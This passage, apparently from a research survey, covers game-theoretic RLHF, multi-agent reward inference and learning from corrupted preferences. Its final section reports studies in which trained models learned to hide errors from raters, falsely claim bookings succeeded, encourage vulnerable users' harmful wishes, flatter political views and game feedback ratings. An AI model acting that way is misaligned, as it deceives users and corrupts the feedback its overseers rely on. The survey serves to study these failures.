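Pásztor and colleagues built a preference function from HelpSteer2, 11,826 dialogues that people had rated on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They fitted one reward model to each attribute and compared each pair of responses by a vote across the five models, treating lower complexity and verbosity as better. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models using RLOO (a standard RLHF algorithm), a language-model version of Nash-MD, and their own method, in which a single model plays both leader and follower. As the follower, it receives the leader's answer and a request to improve it.

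At 0.5 billion parameters, the leader beat the original model 73.4% of the time and RLOO 61.3% of the time, and practically tied with the Nash model. The follower's revisions beat the leader's answers 60.5% of the time. They also beat answers from models the follower had never trained with, winning 66.5% of the time against RLOO and 60.0% against the Nash model. When the Nash model revised its own answers, the revisions won only 49.3% of the time, so having a second attempt doesn't fully explain the follower's gain.

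The advantage over Nash learning shrank in larger models.

| Model size | Leader against Nash | Follower against Nash | Follower against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 50.3% | 59.4% | 80.0% |
| 1.5B | 37.7% | 51.1% | 81.3% |
| 3B | 36.2% | 49.3% | 82.1% |

With 3B-parameter models, an answer followed by a revision did about as well as a single answer from the Nash model. Pásztor and colleagues report that the 3B leader was still improving when training stopped, so longer training might narrow the gap.

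They also gave each model up to five attempts and scored the best one on each attribute. When both sides had five attempts, RLOO's win rate against the original model fell from 59.4% to 33.8%, because the RLOO model had collapsed into repeating a refusal to discuss politics. The Nash model stayed near 72%, while the Stackelberg model rose from 73.8% to 76.5%.

All these win rates come from the same voting function the models trained on, so they measure how well each method optimised its target, which can differ from what people would like. One 1.5B leader scored 85% against the original model, the highest of any setting tried at that size, by answering prompts with short, uninformative requests for more detail.

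For the 8B experiment, Pásztor and colleagues started from Tulu 3, an openly available version of Llama 3.1, and used a 70B model to compare answers during training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the answers, the length-corrected win rate rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. A DPO model from the same starting point scored 33.4%. Without the length correction, the DPO model scored 40.2% and the follower 34.5%. On instructions that a program can check, the follower satisfied 61.9% of prompts, compared with 67.5% for the starting model and 71.7% for the leader. The experiment didn't include a Nash-trained model, so it can't show whether the Nash or Stackelberg game works better at this size.

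### Searching for the preference model's mistakes

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use the sequential game to look for comparisons that a preference model gets wrong, so that people can label them. The true preference is unknown during the search, so they train five preference models on separate data and use their disagreement as a substitute:

minimise over π, maximise over ω: average of Var(x, y, y′)

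Var is the variance of the five predicted probabilities. If all five models give A a 60% chance against B, the variance is zero. If they give 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%, the average is still 60% but the variance is 0.052. The follower looks for a reply that makes the models disagree, and the leader looks for an answer that limits how much they can disagree.

With KL penalties, the equilibrium is unique and has an exact formula. The follower multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(Var/τ_F). Its best achievable value against an answer y is

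v(x, y) = τ_F × log of the average of exp(Var(x, y, y′)/τ_F), over replies y′ from ω₀

and the leader multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(−v/τ_L). Suppose τ_F and τ_L are both 0.05 and the follower has two equally likely replies to A, with variances of 0 and 0.05. It chooses the divisive reply 73% of the time, and v is 0.031. If no reply to B causes disagreement, a leader that started with even odds picks B 65% of the time.

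Formenti and colleagues also give an algorithm whose latest policies converge to this equilibrium, with the distance shrinking by at least a constant factor per step, provided the follower learns faster than the leader. The result covers any fixed payoff on finite sets of prompts and responses, so it also applies to the preference game of Pásztor and colleagues, who had proved convergence only for the average of their policies.

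In the experiments, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash labeled comparisons in place of humans. On 37,614 new comparisons, the average prediction of the five models differed from its label 24.3% of the time. This rate was 8.0% in the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance and 40.6% in the tenth with the highest.

A simpler measure, how close the average prediction is to 50%, was better at finding errors. The tenth of predictions closest to 50% had an error rate of 47.5%. But this measure would fail as the game's objective, because the follower could get the maximum score by copying the leader's answer. Every model gives two identical answers a 50% chance, so the variance across models is zero.

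Training the two policies raised the mean variance on new prompts from 0.0051 to 0.0139. Formenti and colleagues flagged comparisons with variance above a threshold, which they set so that 10% of the untrained policies' comparisons exceeded it. After training, 33.7% exceeded it. DeepSeek then judged 1,600 comparisons from each pair of policies. Flagged errors made up 9.6% of the trained policies' comparisons and 4.4% of the untrained policies'. Counting only cases where DeepSeek favored one side at least 80% of the time, the shares were 7.0% and 2.6%.

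The method looks less useful when labels are scarce. The trained policies produced fewer errors overall, 19.4% against 34.3%. Errors made up 29.7% of their flagged comparisons, while the untrained policies' figures imply about 44% for theirs. Labeling a thousand flagged comparisons would therefore uncover roughly 300 errors from the trained policies and 440 from the untrained ones. To supply those thousand, the untrained policies would need to generate about 10,000 comparisons, against 3,000 for the trained ones. On these numbers, the game saves computation but not labels. It might still find errors that are more useful for retraining, but Formenti and colleagues didn't retrain the preference models to test this.

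The disagreement game's leader was a decent policy, although it was not trained to produce preferred answers. DeepSeek preferred its answers to a Nash-trained model's 54.9% of the time and to a Stackelberg leader's 50.7% of the time. All three started from the same 1.5B model and used the same 2,000 prompts, but the disagreement game ran for 500 training steps and the other two methods for only 63.

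### Real cycles and bad labels

The game form gives a sensible answer when majorities form a cycle, but it is less clear how often they do. Pásztor and colleagues found at least one cycle among twenty responses for 57% of prompts, but their preference function was a vote between five reward models, each with a consistent ranking. Such a vote can produce cycles even if no person's preferences contain one. Some cycles may also be mistakes by the judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were generally less consistent when the compared models were close in quality, and that the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo. A preference model trained on such judgements would learn the judge's biases along with any real cycles.

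Comparing responses directly can help even when preferences have no cycles. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares a Bradley-Terry model with a preference model trained on the same data. On reasoning questions, the preference model was 80.7% accurate and the Bradley-Terry model 74.2% at 2B parameters; at 8B, they were 94.8% and 87.8% accurate. On chat and safety, the two were within two percentage points of each other.

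The flexibility can also reduce accuracy. A reward model learns about a response from every comparison that includes it, whereas a fully general preference model must learn each pair separately. In a simplified case where a true reward exists, Formenti and colleagues show that the general model's worst-case error bound is larger by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of responses. A policy could therefore have larger errors to exploit.

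Ye and colleagues point out that, with limited data, a policy can beat every rival according to the fitted preference model and still do badly by the true preferences. They therefore keep every preference model that fits the data reasonably well and judge each policy by the one least favorable to it. Suppose labelers have compared A with B and B with C many times, but never A with C, and the plausible models put A's chance of being preferred to C anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The cautious policy picks B two-thirds of the time and A one-third, which guarantees it at least a 0.43 chance of being preferred to any rival. A policy that maximizes a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the same data would choose A every time.

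As in other games, this guarantee requires broad coverage, and Ye and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can provide it for long responses. They cite an earlier RLHF run in which the trained policy's responses became, on average, more than 70 billion times as likely as they were under the starting model.

Being cautious where data is missing doesn't protect against false labels where data is plentiful. In both the Nash and Stackelberg games, the players are policies, and the labelers' answers only set the payoffs. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts strategic reporting in a separate branch of research, where the people or groups giving feedback are the players.

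The example with fifteen labelers shows why the Nash solution doesn't remove the incentive to lie. One of them, who ranks the responses A, C, B, can get A picked more often by falsely claiming to prefer B to C. The lie increases B's majority over C from 9–6 to 10–5, which makes C, the only response that beats A, a weaker choice. The Nash policy then picks A 45% of the time instead of 33%, and B and C 27% each.

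## Inferring several agents' rewards from equilibrium play and joint preferences

In the Nash and Stackelberg games for language models, the developer trains both players, and a single preference model sets their payoffs. But drivers, traders and robots from different firms each have their own reward, so predicting or coordinating them requires estimating several rewards at once. The data may be demonstrations, in which the agents act, or comparisons, in which each agent's labeler picks the better of two joint outcomes.

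### What an observed equilibrium reveals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour by assuming the behaviour is close to optimal. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, even with only one agent. With several agents, each agent's optimal behaviour depends on what the others do, so researchers usually assume the agents play a Nash equilibrium.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the feasible reward set as all the rewards under which the observed policies are an equilibrium. A reward here is a list with one reward function per agent. It is feasible if, for every agent i, every situation s and every alternative policy π′ᵢ,

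Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where Vᵢ is agent i's expected discounted total reward and π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' observed policies. The condition considers one agent's deviation at a time and never a joint one.

In a made-up example, two robots carry a table through a building, and each heads for either the left or the right door. If they choose different doors, the table doesn't move. An observer sees both choose the left door every time.

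| Choices | True reward to each robot | Zero reward | Shortcut reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both Right | −1 | 0 | 2 |

In reality the right door opens onto a staircase, and the table falls down it. But all three columns are feasible, because in each one neither robot gains by switching to Right alone. As Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, the zero reward fits any behaviour. In the last column, the right door is a shortcut. The observer can't rule this out, because the robots never go right together and the equilibrium conditions don't constrain the reward for doing so.

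Under the zero reward, a planner has no reason to prefer any behaviour. The shortcut reward is more dangerous. Under it, the robots are in equilibrium when both choose Left or both choose Right, but both choosing Right gives a higher reward. A planner looking for the best equilibrium therefore sends the robots down the stairs.

With a single agent, a reward that makes the observed behaviour strictly better than every alternative leads the planner back to that behaviour. This can fail with several agents. The shortcut reward makes Left strictly better for each robot as long as the other goes left, yet the planner still arrives at different behaviour. A single agent's optimal policies all have the same value, so it doesn't matter much which one the planner finds. With several agents, equilibria can differ in value, so the demonstrators' value is a poor benchmark.

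Freihaut and Ramponi therefore judge an inferred reward by the Nash gap of the resulting policies in the true game. They measure this gap as the largest gain any one agent could make by switching, rather than the sum of all the agents' gains. When both robots go right, each could gain 1 by switching to Left, so the gap is 1 by their measure and 2 by the sum. Neither measure shows whether an equilibrium is good. If the right door really were a shortcut, going left would still have a gap of zero but would earn half as much reward.

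The gap can be about as large as the game allows. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game in which the players' first joint move sends them to one of three states, where they stay. A wrong first move therefore causes a loss at every later step, and the gap is of order 1/(1 − γ), or about 100 times a single step's loss when the discount factor γ is 0.99. This happens even though the learner knows the equilibrium exactly and picks a reward that is feasible and not constant. The example is a worst case and doesn't show how often an algorithm would pick a harmful reward in practice. But Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues had found a similar problem in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they split the task into one single-agent problem per player. The rewards they learned naively lacked structure and produced undesirable behaviour.

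### Using more equilibria, or noisier agents

Freihaut and Ramponi propose one remedy, which is to require a feasible reward to preserve all the true game's equilibria, not just the observed one. They acknowledge that this is hard to apply, because computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general Markov games. It also wouldn't help with the robots, because Both Left is the only equilibrium of their true game and the observer has already seen it. The definition requires true equilibria to remain equilibria but doesn't forbid new ones, so the shortcut reward still counts as feasible.

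Their main remedy is to assume that the agents act somewhat randomly. As in the bilevel method of Yang and colleagues, each agent receives an entropy bonus, with weight λ, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's long-run value. Q is now averaged over what the other agents might do. The result is a quantal response equilibrium, in which every agent takes every action some of the time. In experiments on simple games, rewards inferred from such play correlated more strongly with the true rewards and created no new equilibria in which players act deterministically.

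With λ = 0.5, the robots choose Left 88% of the time. From this the observer can work out Left's average advantage, which is 0.5 × log(0.88/0.12), or 1. Writing R(own choice, partner's choice) for a robot's reward, that gives

0.88 × [R(Left, Left) − R(Right, Left)] + 0.12 × [R(Left, Right) − R(Right, Right)] = 1

One equation can't determine both brackets. For example, a reward of 1.41 when both players choose Left, 0 when they choose differently and 2 when both choose Right satisfies the equation, and so does the true reward. Freihaut and Ramponi show that this limit is general. Without further assumptions, we can infer from behaviour only an action's average reward over the other players' choices.

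They also rely on the entropy bonus to leave only one equilibrium. In games where the players' interests are not directly opposed, the bonus guarantees this only if λ is large enough relative to the rewards. Under the 1.41, 0, 2 reward and λ = 0.5, the game has a second noisy equilibrium in which each robot chooses Right 98% of the time. Robots that followed it in the real building would drop the table on 96% of trips. So noise in the demonstrations narrows the feasible set, but it doesn't always exclude the reward that causes the accident.

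Under the stronger assumption that each reward is a sum of separate terms for the players' actions, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that noisy play determines the reward up to additive constants. The robots' true reward has this form, since each robot adds 0.5 by going left and subtracts 0.5 by going right. An observer who knew this could conclude that Left is worth 1 more than Right whatever the partner does, and so rule out the shortcut. However, the assumption excludes most coordination problems, because in a one-step game with separable rewards, an agent's best action doesn't depend on what the others do.

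*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) instead assumes that, in games between opponents, the reward depends on a limited number of unknown parameters. Noisy equilibrium play then determines the reward if it supplies enough independent equations at every time step. If it doesn't, the method returns the whole set of rewards that fit the observed play.

### Estimating the set from a finite sample

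A learner usually has to estimate the policies from a sample of actions, and small errors in these estimates can cause large errors in the feasible set. Suppose the second robot always goes left, and the first goes right once in a million trips. A player in an exact equilibrium randomises only between actions that are equally good for it, so the first robot's reward must be the same whether both robots go left or they go different ways. If the first robot never goes right, its reward when both go left only has to be at least as high as when they go different ways. A thousand observations would almost certainly look the same in the two cases, although the feasible sets are very different.

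Barbara and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no algorithm can reliably learn the feasible set from exact equilibria in general. The problem becomes learnable if every action that a player uses has at least some minimum probability p. When p is small, the number of observations needed is then roughly proportional to

log(1/δ)/p + (k + log(1/δ))/ε²

where k is the number of actions per player, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The first term is the cost of finding out which actions the players use at all, and the second is the cost of estimating how often they use them. A different way out is to assume only an approximate equilibrium, in which a player may be losing up to α by not switching. This smooths out the jump, but the number of observations can then grow in proportion to 1/α. All these results concern one-shot games between two players.

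### Changing what the other agent responds to

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader that wants to learn a follower's reward in order to choose its own policy well. They prove that in some games, watching one fixed pair of policies reveals too little about that reward and leaves the leader with a loss that no amount of data removes. They instead let the leader vary its policy and watch how the follower responds.

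Suppose a developer makes one of the two robots head visibly for the right door. If there is a staircase behind that door, a partner with λ = 0.5 goes left 88% of the time. Under the 1.41, 0, 2 reward, which fitted the earlier data perfectly, the partner would go left only 2% of the time. A few trials are enough to tell these two cases apart, although each carries a 12% risk of dropping the table.

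The algorithm of Bergerault and colleagues chooses such trials automatically. It assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the follower is noisily rational with a known noise level. In each round, the leader fits the weights by maximum likelihood, finds the policy that would reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain, commits to it and observes one response. After K rounds, the leader's loss compared with the best possible policy is at most proportional to d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can make the worst-case loss shrink faster than 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

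The guarantee also requires a warm-up phase, which can be very long. Its length includes a factor of exp(2ηS), where η measures how consistently the follower picks the better action and S limits the size of the weights. This factor is about 7 when ηS is 1 and about 22,000 when ηS is 5. The algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none, but then the guarantee doesn't apply.

Bergerault and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wildlife reserve, where rangers choose patrols and poachers respond. Over 50 random seeds, it roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods that were given samples from an equilibrium they would normally have to find. The theory and the tests both cover one-shot games played repeatedly, in which the poacher responds to each patrol separately. A poacher who knew that the rangers were learning might do better by misleading them.

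Variety among partners can serve a similar purpose. An agent that helps a colleague may enjoy the task or may care about the colleague, and we can't tell which by watching only that pair. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, find that observing agents in varied groups lets us distinguish the two motives reliably.

### Comparisons with one label per agent

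Preference comparisons can include outcomes that no sensible agent would choose. For example, a labeler can watch a recording of a falling table and prefer the alternative, even if no agent would drop the table in equilibrium.

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extends RLHF to this setting. Each record contains two trajectories of the whole group and one label per agent, showing which trajectory that agent prefers. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to each agent's own total reward. If a robot gets 1 when the table arrives and −1 when it falls, its label favours the safe trip 88% of the time. The method fits a separate reward for each agent and then looks for a Nash equilibrium. Learning is offline, so the learner has a fixed dataset and can't ask for more comparisons.

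The recorded behaviour may not have been an equilibrium, so the learner has to use the labels to verify one. Data on the equilibrium alone are not enough for this, which can be proved with two small games. In both, the row player chooses Top or Bottom and wants a high payoff, while the column player chooses X or Y and wants to keep that payoff low.

| Choices | Row player's payoff in game 1 | Row player's payoff in game 2 | In the dataset |
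|---|---|---|---|
| Top, X | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Top, Y | 1 | 0 | No |
| Bottom, X | 0 | 1 | No |
| Bottom, Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

The equilibrium is Top and X in game 1, and Bottom and Y in game 2. The dataset includes both pairs of actions, but they have the same payoff, so the preference labels split evenly between them in either game. The games differ only in the payoffs when one player deviates, and the dataset has no examples of that.

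No pair of policies is close to equilibrium in both games. Let p be the chance that the row player picks Top and q the chance that the column player picks X. Adding up both players' possible gains gives a Nash gap of 1 − (p + q)/2 in game 1 and (p + q)/2 in game 2. The two gaps sum to 1, so any policies the learner chooses have a gap of at least 0.5 in one of the games, even with unlimited data.

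With a single agent, data on the optimal policy are enough, because a cautious learner can avoid actions it has no data on. In a game, the learner can't stop other players from trying those actions, so data on the equilibrium alone are not enough. It is enough to add data on every deviation by a single player, a condition called unilateral coverage. For the robots, this means trips on which both go left and trips on which only one goes right. The data need not include trips on which both go right. A learner with these data can't tell whether the right door leads to a staircase or a shortcut when both robots take it, but it can confirm that both going left is an equilibrium, which is all the theorem guarantees.

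The algorithm in the proof estimates, for every joint policy π, the sum over agents of

highest plausible value from deviating − lowest plausible value from following π

Plausible here means consistent with the data at a chosen confidence level. With high probability, the true Nash gap is no larger than this sum, so the algorithm returns the policy with the smallest sum. A policy with little data behind it has a large sum because the two values are far apart. The theorem covers linear Markov games, in which the rewards and the chances of moving between situations are weighted sums of known features.

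### Experiments on cooperative tasks

Searching through every joint policy is impractical, so the researchers tested a different algorithm. It trains neural networks to predict each agent's reward and adds a penalty for behaviour that is rare in the dataset. It then trains the agents with value decomposition, a method for teams that treats the group's value as the sum of its members' values.

Each label applies to a whole trajectory, so a reward network can fit the labels equally well by spreading the reward over the trajectory or by putting all of it on the last step. The second solution is harder to learn from, so the researchers penalised sudden changes in predicted reward from one step to the next. This raised scores on two of the four tasks and made no difference or slightly lowered them on the other two. The penalty for rare behaviour had a larger effect. In Overcooked, a game in which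 two cooks share a kitchen, the agents scored 0 without this penalty and about 239 with it at the standard setting.

To test the effect of coverage, the researchers mixed runs by expert teams, weaker teams, random teams and expert teams with one member replaced by a weaker agent. Simulated labelers compared the runs using the true returns and the Bradley-Terry formula. In Reference, the other task shown here, each of two agents must reach a target that only its partner knows.

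| Expert runs | One weaker member | Weaker teams | Random teams | Overcooked score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 238.9 | −18.9 |
| 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 221.8 | −18.8 |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 35.3 | −18.8 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.4 | −29.0 |

Expert runs alone were the worst dataset on both tasks. The second and third rows isolate the effect of unilateral data, since they differ only in whether a quarter of the runs have one weaker member or are more expert runs. The difference is very large in Overcooked and absent in Reference, where adding random runs was enough. In Spread, where agents try to cover several landmarks, all four datasets gave nearly the same score. In Tag, where predators chase prey, the share of expert runs mattered more than variety.

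This supports the practical advice to include mistakes in the data, but it is a weak test of the theorem. The agents maximised the sum of their predicted rewards, and the researchers reported returns rather than Nash gaps. Even in Tag, the prey followed a fixed, pretrained policy. The experiments never required the method to find an equilibrium between agents with conflicting goals, where one agent's deviation at another's expense matters most.

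### When some of the comparisons are corrupt

Nika and colleagues apply their corruption model, in which an attacker alters a share ε of the data, to the same kind of dataset. The attacker can change both the trajectories and the labels, and the damage depends on coverage.

Uniform coverage means that the data contain information about every feature of the game. For the robots, the data would include trips on which both go right. The algorithm fits each agent's reward while setting aside the comparisons that fit worst, and the true reward then lies in a small region around the estimate. The algorithm uses the highest and lowest rewards in that region to bound the Nash gap of each joint policy, and picks the policy with the smallest bound.

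Under unilateral coverage, the fit may leave some reward parameters far from their true values. The algorithm can only guarantee that the true reward explains the data about as well as the estimate does. It therefore searches among the rewards that fit about this well for one that maximizes the equilibrium's gap, then looks for a policy with a small gap under that reward. The search depends on how the equilibrium's gap changes with the reward, which can't be computed directly because the equilibrium is unknown. Nika and colleagues approximate this change using the difference in average features between the two policies that generated the recorded trajectories. This works because those policies cover the equilibrium and deviations from it.

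Both algorithms have to evaluate every joint policy, and even a toy game with two agents, two actions each, ten situations and ten steps has 2²⁰⁰ deterministic ones. To avoid this search, Nika and colleagues settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint plan, possibly with coordinated randomness, from which no agent would gain by opting out in advance and following its own policy. A traffic light provides coordinated randomness, for example, by showing one driver green exactly when it shows the other red. The equilibrium is called coarse because each agent must decide whether to follow the plan before seeing its instruction, so the plan may include instructions that an agent would rather ignore once it sees them. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse is not true.

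Such plans are much easier to compute. At each step of the game, starting from the last, every agent repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that have done well against the others. The average of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, with an error inversely proportional to the number of rounds of updates.

| Coverage | Solution | Error from corruption | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
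| Uniform | Nash equilibrium | Nearly proportional to ε | Intractable |
| Unilateral | Nash equilibrium | Proportional to √ε | Intractable |
| Unilateral | Coarse correlated equilibrium | Proportional to √ε | Quasi-polynomial |

Cutting corruption from 1% to 0.01% reduces the error term almost a hundredfold under uniform coverage, but only tenfold under unilateral coverage. Nobody knows whether the √ε rate is the best possible. Earlier work achieved the same rate for a single agent, so having several agents doesn't worsen it.

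Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. The main term in the running time is (nd) raised to the power log(1/ε), where n is the number of agents, d is the number of features and ε is the fraction of the data that is corrupted. With nd = 100 and 1% corruption, this is about 1.6 billion operations if the logarithm is natural and constants are left out. At 0.1% corruption it is about 66 trillion, so the algorithm takes longer when the data are cleaner.

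The error bounds also contain large factors. Under uniform coverage, one factor grows exponentially with the number of steps H and is at least 22,000 for ten steps. Under unilateral coverage, the corruption term grows as H^(5/2) × n × d^(3/4) × √ε. For two agents, ten steps, ten features and 1% corruption, this is about 356, but the size of the rewards in such a game limits the Nash gap to about 126. Unless the omitted constants are small, the theorem guarantees nothing at that level of corruption. The algorithms may do much better than their bounds, but Nika and colleagues report no experiments and leave implementation to future work. All three guarantees are for linear Markov games.

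Under this model, a record is corrupt if any part of it has changed, and every record contains a label for every agent. If one labeler out of ten misreports in 60% of the comparisons, 60% of the records are corrupt, although only 6% of the labels are false. The guarantees require the fraction of corrupt records, ε, to be below one half, so they no longer apply if even one labeler with a stake in the outcome misreports in half of the comparisons.

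## Learning systems that influence the people who rate them

PARL assumes that people's judgement of a given behaviour stays the same, but an assistant that talks to its rater can change that judgement. For example, a travel assistant might try to book a flight to New York and get an error. If it admits this, the user will probably give it a thumbs-down. It might get a thumbs-up by saying that the flight is booked, or by persuading the user that New York isn't worth visiting in this weather.

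Either outcome can occur without anyone intending it. Training strengthens whatever tends to precede good ratings, so if such replies occasionally occur by chance and score better than the honest one, they become more common. The agent's own actions affect the standard by which it is judged, as in the riggable processes that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

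A rater with stable, sensible preferences can still reward deception. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see only part of what the AI did. Such a rater forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the behaviour by its average reward under that belief, here called its apparent value. The rater's comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with apparent values in place of true ones. Standard RLHF interprets the comparisons as if they were based on true values, so it favours the policy with the highest apparent value.

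In one example, an assistant has installed graphics drivers and can now stop or try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The rater reads only the log. Stopping is worth 1 in total, a successful installation 11 and a failed one −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages. This doesn't change the log of a successful installation, but a failure leaves no trace in the log. Users dislike hidden failures slightly more than visible ones, so hidden failures are worth −5.

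When the log shows only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there or hidden a failure. A rater who thinks these are equally likely gives the log an apparent value of (1 − 5)/2 = −2, which is higher than the −4 for a failure that isn't hidden. The table shows the averages for this rater when installations succeed half the time, and for a more suspicious rater when they rarely succeed.

| Assistant's choice | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
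|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy is to install and show any errors, but RLHF selects a policy that hides them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the selected policy looks better to raters than the best policy does, and that raters overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy. Here they overestimate the selected policy by 1.5 on average.

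Hiding errors no longer benefits the assistant in this case once the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/6. Suspicion can also cause harm, though. In the second case, the assistant should stop, but the suspicious rater would assume that it had hidden a failure. RLHF therefore selects an installation that fails nine times out of ten, because the rater can see the failures. This is overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less.

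Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a policy worse than the best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They assume that a given situation always looks the same to the rater, and that the best policy scores lower under RLHF than the selected one.

A developer who knew what raters believed could take those beliefs into account when fitting the reward. In four settings where standard RLHF had chosen the wrong policy, this method found the right one in three. In the fourth, the 50% case above, the assistant still hid errors.

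The log of a successful installation doesn't show whether error messages were off, so the comparisons reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. If the rater thinks them equally likely, a value of 11 for both fits exactly as well as 1 for a success with messages on and 21 for a success with them off. A policy trained on the second pair of values would hide errors, and no amount of extra data would rule that pair out.

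This ambiguity doesn't arise in another example, where the assistant can produce either a short log or a detailed one and the comparisons determine the values up to a harmless constant. Whenever comparisons determine the values this way, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the reward. The developer still needs a good model of what each rater infers from what they see, which is feasible for a toy log but much harder for an agent that has spent hours changing files and visiting websites.

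### Training on simulated users

Lang and colleagues worked out which policies RLHF would favour in small, fully specified problems. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training would lead a language model to similar behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and let it talk to simulated users. In most settings, a Llama model also played the users.

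In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest model and picked out those that users rated especially well or badly. They then trained the model on these with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs good and bad examples but no paired comparisons. They repeated this until ratings stopped improving.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
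| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about a booking error | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Conversations in which they took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although it often contradicted the model's safety training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

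At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. This is plausible for bookings, since no user can see the failed attempt, but not for therapy, where many people would value hard truths. The researchers therefore made most therapy users reward good advice. The rest, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement.

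Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising everyone else properly. Treating the two groups differently earns more reward than answering everyone in the same style. The model did this even without being told that these users were gullible. Paid annotators are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on average.

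Existing models react to information about the user without further training. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models with questions written for synthetic personas. Putting the matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, by 7 percentage points.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. The other remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini as an outside annotator to veto conversations it judged harmful, which were then removed before training. The researchers tested vetoes based on a general instruction, a list of written principles and a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples. Vetoes often reduced harm, but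 no version was clearly best.

The vetoes fell short because the annotator was, in effect, a second rater that missed some kinds of harm. In therapy and politics, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it passed. In bookings and risky advice, it missed much of the harm. With vetoes, the booking model stopped claiming false successes and instead learned to talk users out of their trips.

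Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, for example, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the therapy model's scores but did not make it much less harmful, so a developer relying on these tests might wrongly conclude that the safety data had worked.

These experiments show what training does if some users reward harmful behaviour and the model can recognise them, but not how many such users exist. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad advice, and they acknowledge that the risky-choice setting, where the harmful choice always turns out to be enjoyable, is unrealistic. They ran no tests with real users, partly for ethical reasons.

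### What real users reward

The clearest test on a deployed system comes from Meta, where Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies users would give a heart. They added this prediction to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each.

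| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. The trained chatbots asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the most heavily trained one sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. This behavior influences the circumstances in which people give ratings, but it is much milder than deceiving them. The 28% increase in hearts was also small in absolute terms, from about 0.10% of replies to 0.13%.

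A chatbot can also affect what users ask next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can improve its score without improving its answer to any given prompt, by leading users towards prompts it handles well. For example, it can suggest an easy follow-up task.

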